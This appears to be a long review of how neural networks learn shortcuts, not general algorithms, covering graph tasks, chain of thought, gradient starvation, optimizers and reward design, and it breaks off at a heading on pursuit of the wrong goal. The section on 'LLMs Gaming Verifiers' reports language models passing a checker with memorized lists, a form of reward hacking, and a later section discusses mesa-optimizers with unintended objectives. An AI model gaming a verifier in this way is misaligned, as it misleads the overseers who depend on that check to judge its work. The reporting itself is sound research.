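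The task became easier to learn as the graph gained nodes. In a five-node chain, each node has a path to or from only four others, which gives the model little evidence about the node's position. In a 40-node chain, each node has 39 such relations. The model therefore probably failed on short chains because it had too little evidence, not too little capacity. Ye and colleagues' models, by contrast, received a new graph each time and could not rely on coordinates learned for particular nodes.

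### Shallow solutions to long sequences

Before these graph studies, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examined how a network with few layers handles a task with many steps. An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. One example tracks parity, which is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and changes state at every 1.

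The obvious method updates the state once per input, which would take 100 layers for 100 inputs. For parity, a transformer can instead count the ones in a single attention layer and then determine whether the total is odd. For automata in general, it can combine the effects of neighboring inputs in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on, which handles 100 inputs in seven rounds.

Liu and colleagues called these solutions shortcuts because they use far fewer layers than the task has steps. In theory, they are exact algorithms, not heuristics. In the best of 20 runs, transformers with up to 16 layers learned to follow all 19 automata in the study with more than 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 inputs, although training was unstable.

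The learned solutions were less reliable on other data. Accuracy on parity fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. This is probably because the model has to learn separately whether each total is odd or even. A sequence of 100 random bits contains between 35 and 65 ones more than 99% of the time, so training provides almost no evidence about other totals. The method is exact in theory, but the learned version was a shortcut in the usual sense because it relied on the totals that were common in training.

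An LSTM, which updates its state one input at a time, stayed accurate in these tests. Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer to output each intermediate state and attend mainly to recent ones, and it stayed accurate too.

### How written steps increase capacity

Without written intermediate steps, a transformer's number of layers limits how many operations it can perform one after another. Writing such steps, usually called a chain of thought, eases this limit because the model reads each step back as input and passes through all its layers again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T steps, a transformer can perform up to T operations in sequence.

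The ends of a chain of 100 nodes are 99 edges apart. Ye and colleagues' simplified model needs five layers to connect them, because four layers reach only 81 edges. A one-layer transformer can connect them by writing out the chain one node at a time, in 99 steps.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey these limits in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. They consider transformers with a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the input. Without writing out intermediate steps, such transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote. Tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements is probably outside this class, although nobody has proved it.

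The benefit depends on how many steps the model writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) found that transformers gain little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but gain significant power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

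Adding layers is another way to increase capacity. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers can solve connectivity in directed graphs if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input size. Widening a network at fixed depth is much less effective, since the width would probably have to grow impractically fast.

These results establish that suitable weights exist. They do not show that training finds them.

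### Whether models learn to reason on longer problems

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed on whether transformers extend their reasoning to problems longer than those they were trained on. Several earlier studies had found that transformers did well on problems of the training length but had limited success on longer ones.

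Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, compared models that write out a proof with models that answer directly. They fine-tuned existing language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements required longer ones.

Writing proofs generally helped models on varied sets of statements with fairly short proofs, but models that answered directly did better on less varied sets. The gap reached 50 percentage points on statements about fitting pigeons into too few holes, some of which need extremely long proofs. The models that wrote proofs did worse partly because they kept writing without reaching an answer.

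The test measured only the final answer, and Tong and colleagues found that a correct answer did not always come with a valid proof. The direct models' higher accuracy also does not show that they learned a general procedure.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, explain why the extra capacity from written steps may not carry over to longer problems. They analyzed an idealized learner with a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of representing position. They proved that, even with written steps, this learner is guaranteed to generalize to longer inputs only for problems in TC⁰. Written steps let a transformer represent solutions to harder problems, but under these conditions the learner will fail on some longer versions of them.

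Most of the difficulty comes from copying long strings and from finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Kraus and colleagues deal with the first by giving each location its own marker token, so that the model can find its place. For the second, they record each change along with the old value. If a variable has changed from 0 to 1 twice and from 1 to 0 once, its current value must be 1, so the model can find the value by counting changes without knowing their order.

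The idealized learner can provably extend any computation to longer inputs if its supply of markers grows with the problem. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary written steps on parity, logical formulas and rearrangements did not generalize to longer problems. New formats for the steps improved their results. Whether step-by-step training produces a general procedure therefore depends partly on how the steps are written.

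### Why hard examples are not enough

Hard examples can expose a shortcut, as pairs of equal-length numbers do for digit counting. But training on hard problems can fail to teach a model to reason. Ye and colleagues' results show this for problems the network cannot solve. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also happen when the network has enough capacity.

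Their task uses two separate chains of directed edges. Given a starting node, the model has to name the last node in that chain, and it can write any number of intermediate nodes first. A one-layer transformer can solve this by moving forward one node at a time. It can also succeed by moving back and forth along the chain until it happens to reach the end. The researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, so both methods could earn nearly full reward.

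If enough training examples start near the end of a chain, a model with a slight initial preference for moving forward provably learns to move forward at almost every step. It then also solves examples that start much farther from the end. If every example starts far from the end, the model barely changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

As a simplification, suppose the model moves forward with probability p at each step, and any wrong step leaves it with a 50% chance of answering correctly. Its chance of success from k steps away is then ½ + ½pᵏ.

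| Distance from the end | Success with p = 0.5 | Success with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 75% | 80% |
| 20 steps | 50.00005% | 50.002% |

Improving p clearly raises the reward close to the end, but from 20 steps away the difference is far too small to guide training. Because p is the same at every distance, what the model learns on short examples also helps it on long ones.

The theorem is about longer walks in graphs of the same size, not larger graphs. In its setup, every node and edge has its own token, so the vocabulary grows with the graph, much as in the solution Kraus and colleagues proposed.

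Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 did far better at level 15 than the model trained only on level 15. In a further experiment, easy problems still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems the same, so the benefit did not come only from greater variety.

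They also checked what method the model had learned, using problems whose equations formed a single chain. In 98 of 100 correct solutions, the model traced the chain back from the requested variable and then calculated the values in order. A language model labeled the solutions, and the check covered only the tested model's written steps, not its internal computations.

The model also failed at level 15 when training included only very simple problems. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify the minimal mixture of difficulties that works.

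## How gradients, noise, optimizer and objective tilt the choice

A network can learn a shortcut even when it has enough capacity for the general algorithm and the training data favor that algorithm. The features that gradient descent learns first affect how much gradient remains for learning the others. Label noise, the optimizer and the training objective can all make a shortcut more or less likely.

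### Why easy features come first

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the shape of the loss to explain the order in which a network learns features, which are properties of the input it can use, such as the number of digits in a number. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a bowl that is steeper in some directions than others. The gradient in each direction is the steepness multiplied by the remaining error, so steep directions dominate each update. The paper argues that in transformers the steep directions correspond to syntax and the shallow ones to meaning.

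Suppose one direction has a steepness of 1 and another 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.5. Each step then removes half of the remaining error in the steep direction and 0.5% in the shallow one. After ten steps, 0.1% of the error remains in the steep direction and 95% in the shallow one. The shallow direction takes about 1,400 steps to reach 0.1%.

In this example the network eventually learns the harder feature. Cross-entropy can cause a more lasting problem when several features predict the answer to the same example. If a network gives the correct answer probability p, the gradient on that answer's score has size 1 − p. Once one feature has brought p close to 1, the example contributes little gradient for learning the others.

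*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proved that this happens with two overlapping features in a simplified, very wide network.

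It also showed the effect on points in a plane that form two curved groups. When no straight line could separate the groups, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to open a narrow straight gap between the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large outputs did.

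Starvation is not always harmful. If the dominant feature also holds in new data, ignoring the weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

### When 1% of examples contradict the shortcut

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A shortcut gives the right one on 99% of the training examples, and a general rule gives it on all of them. The table shows how strongly the 99% and the remaining 1% each pull the network toward the general rule as the network grows more confident in the shortcut. Each pull is the group's share of the examples multiplied by 1 − p.

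| Probability of the shortcut's answer | Pull from the 99% that fit | Pull from the 1% that contradict | Total pull toward the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.099 | 0.009 | 0.108 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.020 |
| 99.9% | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 0.011 |

At the start, examples that fit the shortcut supply 99% of the gradient and examples that contradict it supply 1%. Once the network gives the shortcut's answer 99.9% probability, the contradicting examples supply about ten times as much gradient as all the others together. By then the total pull toward the general rule has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.01, an effect called gradient starvation. The pull can't fall below 0.01 while the network still gets the contradicting examples wrong, but it would shrink toward zero if every example fitted the shortcut.

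The contradicting examples also push the network to rely less on the shortcut. A network that used only the shortcut would reach its lowest loss at 99%, where the two groups' gradients on the shortcut cancel. The tenfold ratio therefore describes a temporary stage of training rather than the point where such a network would settle.

### When imbalanced data help

*When Data Imbalance Helps* uses similar reasoning to explain why a more reliable shortcut sometimes led networks to the general rule. The researchers trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even.

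They varied how many of the 16,384 training lists fitted the shortcut, and tested the networks on 2,048 lists where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. A run counted as a success if the network got every test list right at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data. The table shows the share of 30 runs that succeeded.

| Network | 50% fit the shortcut | 70% fit | 90% fit |
|---|---|---|---|
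| One layer, one attention head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head per layer | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads per layer | 0% | 43% | 77% |

When 90% of the lists fit the shortcut, the two-layer networks learned it first and got nearly every test list wrong. In the successful runs, test accuracy later rose to 100% while accuracy on the other lists stayed high. The rise began after a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes. By the end of training, successful networks with two heads per layer put 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in unsuccessful ones.

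The paper's explanation is that lists fitting the shortcut produce little gradient once the network has learned it, so most of the gradient then comes from lists that contradict it. At 90%, the contradicting lists produced 16.8 times as much gradient as the fitting ones in networks with two layers and two heads, and 8.8 times as much in networks with one layer and one head.

The one-layer figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If these are averages within each group, a network that has settled on the shortcut should show a ratio of 9, because nine times as many lists each pull the other way with a ninth of the strength. At 70%, the expected ratio is 7/3, or about 2.3, and the one-layer networks had 2.4. These ratios indicate that the two groups' pulls cancel out. Only the excess above 9 in the two-layer networks could favor the general rule, and since the researchers measured it at the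 end of training, it might be a result of the change rather than its cause. They leave causal tests to future work.

The failures at 50% also need a different explanation, because the networks failed to find the general rule even though the shortcut carried no information about the answer. Odd-or-even rules are hard for gradient descent because no part of the input predicts the answer on its own. An imbalance makes the largest number predictive, so a network can first learn to use that number and then correct its answers with the other four.

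That would also explain why an imbalance in the opposite direction helped. In another version of the task, the answer was the sum's remainder after division by 3, and the shortcut used the first number's remainder. The larger two-layer networks succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right 50% of the time. They never succeeded when it was right 33% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

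The benefit depended on the task. When the shortcut used the largest number's remainder after division by 3, the larger two-layer networks succeeded in at most 27% of runs, and a one-layer network reached 50%. With numbers from 0 to 10, the larger two-layer networks always succeeded on the odd-or-even task, even without an imbalance.

In one setting with stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs reached perfect test accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later returned to the shortcut. The researchers did not test the standard methods for rebalancing data, so their results do not show that engineers should stop using those methods.

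### When noise hides the general rule

Wrong labels make a general rule less rewarding to learn. Paren (2026) studied this in *Sometimes less is more* with strings of bits, where the correct answer depends on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this rule harder to find, and changing some of the answers makes the rule less reliable.

Wrong labels reduce how much the rule can lower training loss, but not how much memorizing can. With no wrong labels, the rule can lower the loss from 0.693 nats, the loss from guessing, to zero. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that applies the rule with the right level of confidence still has a loss of 0.325 nats. If 40% are wrong, its loss is 0.673 nats, only 0.02 better than guessing. A network that memorizes every training label, including the wrong ones, can still reach a loss of zero.

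Paren compared small transformers with simple feed-forward networks, which have no attention layers. The feed-forward networks handled noise worse, often memorizing noisy labels instead of learning the rule. With enough data, though, they were better than the transformers at learning reliable rules on long strings. Larger training sets widened both differences.

Another experiment compared several weak heuristics with one perfect rule. Each input had five easy features that were right 60% of the time and one harder feature that was always right. If the easy features make independent errors, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of the training data, but they generally failed to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits. When the easy features had only two bits each, this failure began at 14 bits.

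Paren then supplied new examples at every step so that the networks could not memorize them. The feed-forward networks improved, but the transformers often did worse, even after 100,000 training steps. Preventing memorization was not enough to make the transformers learn the rule.

More data could also hurt transformers when training time was fixed. The table shows their accuracy on 18-bit strings without noise. In the last two columns, the number of training steps grew in proportion to the data.

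| Training examples | Training accuracy, 10,000 steps | Test accuracy, 10,000 steps | Training accuracy, scaled steps | Test accuracy, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

After 10,000 steps, the transformers had mostly memorized the smallest training set and had not begun to fit the largest. With longer training, they learned the rule perfectly from 80,000 examples. Varied data can therefore make the general rule learnable but slow the learning so much that a short training run ends before the model learns it.

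The comparison between the two kinds of network does not isolate the effect of attention, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and the networks also differed in learning rate and regularization.

### Optimizers that learn features at more even rates

The choice of optimizer can change the order in which a model learns things, even when the data and the loss stay the same. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4.

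Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a set of separate directions, each with its own strength. It keeps the directions but makes all the strengths roughly equal. Suppose a gradient has a strength of 100 in the direction of an easy feature and 1 in the direction of a harder one. Gradient descent moves 100 times as far toward the easy feature as toward the harder one, while Muon moves about equally far toward both.

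In a simplified network, gradient descent learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed. Muon therefore lacks this form of simplicity bias, so it might seem to protect against shortcuts.

The experimental results were mixed. The researchers trained networks to recognize handwritten digits in images where the position of one added pixel also revealed the digit. Networks trained with ordinary gradient descent relied on the handwriting alone for longer than those trained with Muon, which started using the pixel early. They also reached higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the dominant feature, and Muon did better.

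Muon did worse than gradient descent on a task where the general rule was a structure shared by many cases. A small transformer had to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers in equal jumps. For example, a forward jump of three gives 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The training data contained forward jumps of one, two and three, but backward jumps of only one and three. With gradient descent, the transformer predicted the missing backward jumps of two nearly as well as forward ones. With Muon, it predicted them poorly and appeared to have learned each jump more separately.

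In another task, a network had to connect seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found a shared solution that worked for all 49. The simplified version of Muon also fitted the training data perfectly, but by memorizing the 14 combinations. All these networks were tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that engineers don't yet know how to train large models with plain gradient descent.

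Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an optimizer designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li et al., 2026) proves that SAM has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent in a simplified attention model.

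The theorem gives the direction of this effect but not its size, which can be small. In an example that meets the theorem's conditions, one feature is eight times as strong as another. Gradient descent then takes 96 times as long to learn the weaker feature as the stronger one, and SAM takes 88 times as long.

SAM takes a lot of compute, so Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to get a similar effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a small language model on 262,000 math problems and tracked its loss on each one. When fine-tuning larger models, they repeated the roughly 38% of problems that the small model had learned slowly. This improved accuracy on math benchmarks by up to 18% in relative terms, with Muon as well as with a standard optimizer. Repeating random problems made little difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy.

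These gains show that paying more attention to difficult examples can help, but the researchers did not check whether the models had replaced shortcuts with general methods. Their results are compatible with the findings on Muon. A weaker simplicity bias helps if the general rule is the harder solution, but hurts if the general rule is a simple structure the network would otherwise have found first.

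### Whether one inductive bias can suit many tasks

If the best bias depends on the task, a model that must do many tasks may need a compromise. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the fixed nonlinear functions inside a small transformer with adjustable curves. They fitted the curves to one task, using data held out from weight training. They then froze the curves and trained new transformers from scratch, on the same task or on others.

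On algorithmic tasks such as addition and copying, the customized transformers did much better than standard ones. They learned four-digit addition two to three times faster, for example, and varied less from run to run. But most of the benefits did not transfer to other tasks. A transformer customized for one task often did worse than a standard one on another, unless the two tasks were closely related.

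On language and computer code, by contrast, customized transformers predicted the next token only slightly better than standard ones. On a collection of children's stories, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 2.4, depending on model size. The customized versions also worked about equally well across the language and code data sets.

The standard transformer's biases therefore seem to suit language better than algorithms. This may be one reason language models that write fluently can still rely on heuristics for arithmetic. But Teney and colleagues customized each transformer for a single task, so they don't know whether one architecture could suit both. They also note that the differences might disappear with more data.

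### Why cross-entropy rewards larger margins on a shortcut

The objective can favor a shortcut even when another feature perfectly predicts the answer. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces this to how cross-entropy treats margins. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the other answer's score, and is positive when the network is right.

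For a margin m, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). This never reaches zero, so a network that already gets every example right can still lower its loss by increasing its margins. Raising a margin from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005 nats. In a linear model that can separate the two answers, training keeps enlarging the weights, and their proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest sum of squared weights.

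A feature with large values needs only small weights. Suppose a reliable feature is +1 or −1 and always points to the right answer, while a shortcut is +10 or −10 and is wrong on one training example. That example also has a unique feature of size 10, which the model can use to memorize it.

| Solution | Weight on reliable feature | Weight on shortcut | Weight on unique feature | Smallest margin | Sum of squared weights |
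|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable feature only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortcut and memorizing | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |

Using the shortcut and memorizing the exception takes far smaller weights than using the reliable feature. The max-margin solution mixes the two, but on ordinary examples it gets about 95% of its margin from the shortcut. If each exception has its own unique feature, the reliable feature contributes more than the shortcut only when there are at least 25 exceptions.

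Puli and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear model with 300 features and 1,000 training examples. One feature always matched the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large matched it 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training. In a test where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It had used the noise to memorize the training examples that contradicted the shortcut.

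As a remedy, Puli and colleagues proposed losses that start to rise again once a margin passes a set threshold. These losses push all the margins toward the same value, which the reliable feature can provide on every example. They proved that a linear model with fewer features than training examples relies only on the reliable feature if its margins on those examples are all equal.

The proof does not extend to models with enough spare features to memorize every exception. In the table, both solutions already give equal margins, so the new losses would not rule out the shortcut. The losses still reduced shortcut learning in neural networks on several image and language tasks, without shortcut labels in the training data.

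### How averaging over tokens dilutes the difficult ones

Language models usually learn from the average loss over all tokens, although only a few tokens may require an algorithm to predict. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that most of training goes to common words and phrases before a model learns the rare tokens that matter for generalization.

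Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and one of them is a digit that the model has to calculate. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3 nats on that token. Learning the algorithm would therefore lower the average loss by only 0.0023 nats per token, which a slight improvement in predicting common words could match.

The gradients are similarly unequal. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 90% on the 999 easy tokens and 10% on the digit, the easy tokens together produce about 111 times as much gradient as the digit. If it reaches 99.99% on the easy tokens with the digit still at 10%, the digit produces nine times as much as all of them combined.

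That second stage is the same saturation that occurs with a shortcut, but it rarely happens with ordinary text. Many different words can follow "the", so even an ideal model keeps making errors on common tokens. In a well-trained model, the resulting gradients cancel on average, but they vary from batch to batch and can obscure the weak signal from the digit. Averaging over tokens is therefore more likely to delay the learning of an algorithm than to prevent it, and the delay matters most in short fine-tuning runs.

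### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Reinforcement learning can avoid this dilution by scoring a whole answer instead of every token. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward scores the steps that lead to it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the trade-off. Outcome rewards are reliable if the checker is, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards give more information, but they often come from another trained model, which can be biased or exploited.

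The difference in information can be large. In the simplified version of the chain task that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied, a model 20 steps from the end gains almost no outcome reward by moving forward 60% of the time instead of 50%, whereas a reward for the share of forward steps would rise by 10 percentage points.

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school math problems, using a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The process reward was the share of the model's calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. For 45 of the problems, the researchers also rated whether the written reasoning was logically valid.

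| Reward | Correct final answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 56% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Models trained this way wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. The reward checked each calculation separately, so it did not require the calculations to form a coherent argument. A small reward for the final answer raised valid reasoning to 60% with little loss of accuracy.

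The ratings cover few problems, and 22% of 45 is only ten solutions. The untrained model also had to answer without writing out steps, so its accuracy is not a fair baseline for judging the value of reinforcement learning.

Other researchers have had less success with process rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many designs, including rules that checked intermediate values and a language model that judged each step, but none helped on the three model sizes and two data sets tested. Plausible rewards also differed greatly between linear algebra and logic, which made a general method hard to design.

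A model can earn a bonus for convincing steps that lead to a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this by comparing wrong solutions only with each other. If three wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, subtracting their average gives bonuses of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The model still learns which attempt was closest, but the bonuses add up to zero, so wrong solutions gain nothing as a group.

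The quality of the final check can matter as much as the choice between steps and answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explained the directions. A correct rule might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes a check that only compares directions, but it amounts to memorizing because it can't predict a new train's direction.

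The researchers detected these lists by giving the trains and cars new names and checking the same output again. Only a real rule still works after the renaming. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, often produced lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained this way, never did.

The lists became more common as the problems got harder. Of the 498 lists, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort.

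These model families differ in many other ways, so Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models with different checks. The model whose reward depended only on the directions increasingly produced answers that failed after the names changed, while the model whose reward included the name change did not. Both rewards judged only the final output, so in this case a stricter check was enough to remove the incentive to memorize, without rewarding individual steps. The experiment used a single kind of logic puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open how far the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

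## What each kind of solution means for prediction when the data change

A model that uses a known shortcut can be as easy to predict on new data as one that uses a general algorithm. A model that uses a bag of heuristics is usually harder to predict than either. Predictable behavior can still be wrong, because a shortcut may fail just as its description implies, or an algorithm may correctly carry out the wrong task.

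### Three ways the data can change

Suppose again that a network is trained to pick the larger of two numbers, with lengths of 1 to 20 digits equally likely. After training, the numbers can get longer, for example up to 40 digits. A cue can stop predicting the outcome, as digit count does when both numbers always have the same length. Or the goal can change, so that the user wants the smaller number instead.

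| Change | Digit counting | Bag of heuristics | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of 1 to 40 digits | 98.75% right | Depends on which rules cover longer numbers | 100% right, within the network's capacity |
| Both numbers always equally long | 50% right | Right where enough other rules cover the pair | 100% right |
| User wants the smaller number | 2.5% right | Mostly wrong where it used to be right | 0% right |

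Digit counting is more accurate on the longer numbers, because fewer pairs have the same number of digits, but only if the network can still count the digits. A trained network may fail to apply even a simple rule to longer inputs, as happened with the transformers that tracked parity.

When the goal changes, full comparison does worst of all, scoring zero, while digit counting gets half of the ties right by guessing. This score of zero is as easy to predict as the earlier 100%, because the network does exactly what it did before. The network could follow the new goal only if the goal were part of its input and had varied during training.

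### The argument that algorithms are easier to predict

The argument for expecting a general algorithm to be more predictable than heuristics has three premises:

1. A general algorithm has a short description, so anyone who knows it can work out what it will do with a new input.
2. Researchers can find out which algorithm a network has learned.
3. The assumptions behind the algorithm still hold after the data change.

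A bag of heuristics has no short description. To predict Llama3-8B's answer to a new subtraction problem, someone would need to know what thousands of neurons do and how their effects add up. The number of relevant neurons is a poor guide to whether the answer will be correct, since Nikankin and colleagues found more matching heuristics on prompts the model got wrong than on those it got right.

### Precise forecasts from a known shortcut

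Some shortcuts, like general algorithms, have short descriptions. If a network has learned the halfway shortcut in Kawata and colleagues' copying task and the second trigger is at position 101, it will copy the token at position 51, whatever the right answer is. We can therefore predict which wrong token the network will copy, as well as that it will fail.

Degree counting also allows an exact prediction for the two separate ten-node cliques in Ye and colleagues' graph task, because it gives every pair of nodes the same score. If the network labels the 90 pairs inside the cliques as connected, it must also wrongly label the 100 pairs between them as connected, so it gets 90 of 190 pairs right, or 47%.

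The network's output is harder to predict for two separate chains. Nodes at the ends have fewer edges than nodes in the middle, so the output also depends on the score threshold for labeling a pair as connected. A real network may also combine degree counting with some edge following, in which case the prediction depends on the strength of each.

An algorithm with a short description can also give individual answers that are hard to predict. A chess program that searches through possible moves may have a fairly short description, but the only practical way to find its next move may be to run it. Someone who knows that it searches well can still predict that it will usually beat a weak player, but not which moves it will play.

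### Finding out what a network has learned

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method for training agents that choose their actions with a decision tree that people can read. In one test, an agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers saw from the tree that the agent had learned to solve this one layout and not the general task. They expected it to get stuck if they moved the goal and the lava, and it did.

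Most large networks have no such tree to read, and finding an algorithm inside one may not be enough to predict its behavior. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network that computes some solutions by looking ahead. These solutions can influence later computation, yet competing heuristics can still override them in the final output. In those cases, a prediction based only on the look-ahead would be wrong. A reliable prediction also requires knowing which part of the network determines the output for a given input.

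Researchers can also try to forecast behavior from how a network was trained, without examining its internal computations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments that differed from the training ones.

### When training produces search

Search is a general algorithm that compares possible actions or plans and picks the one that scores highest on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examine when training would produce a network that runs such a search internally. They call this network a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer's objective is whatever worked well in training, which may differ from the one the engineers specified.

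A system's behavior alone does not show that it searches. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't compare ways of doing so.

Their main argument is that varied environments favor search. They treat training as a limited budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions). Training can use this budget to tune the network's responses to each of N situations. It can also use f(x) bits to build a search procedure, which then contributes x bits of selection in whatever situation the network meets. Each situation receives a total of

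**(P − f(x))/N + x**

Training is assumed to choose the x that maximizes this total. For example, suppose P is 10,000 and a search procedure that contributes x bits takes x² bits to build.

| Situations | Best value of x | Total bits per situation with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

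Search adds almost nothing when there are ten situations. With 1,000, it gives each situation ten times as much selection as tuning alone does, because tuning divides the budget among all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, but a heuristic such as "more digits wins" works in many situations, so training does not have to learn it again for each one. Variety therefore favors search only if no simple rule covers most of the situations.

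A preference for short descriptions can also favor search. A list of every turn in one long maze may take more bits than a procedure for finding a path through any maze, so training on that maze alone might still produce the general procedure. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, simple rules are enough for perfect play, so search has no advantage.

A penalty on running time also favors heuristics, because rules learned during training leave the network less to compute when it runs. So does gradient descent, which has to reach a search procedure through small changes that mostly improve performance, and a partly formed search procedure may not help. Search is easier, however, for a network that can store intermediate results, because it has more time to compute.

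Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory, without experiments, and expected learned search mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since studied it in trained networks, including in the work on chess. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a recurrent network plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. These cases show that networks can learn to look ahead or plan, but they do not test whether the formula correctly describes when they do.

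### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

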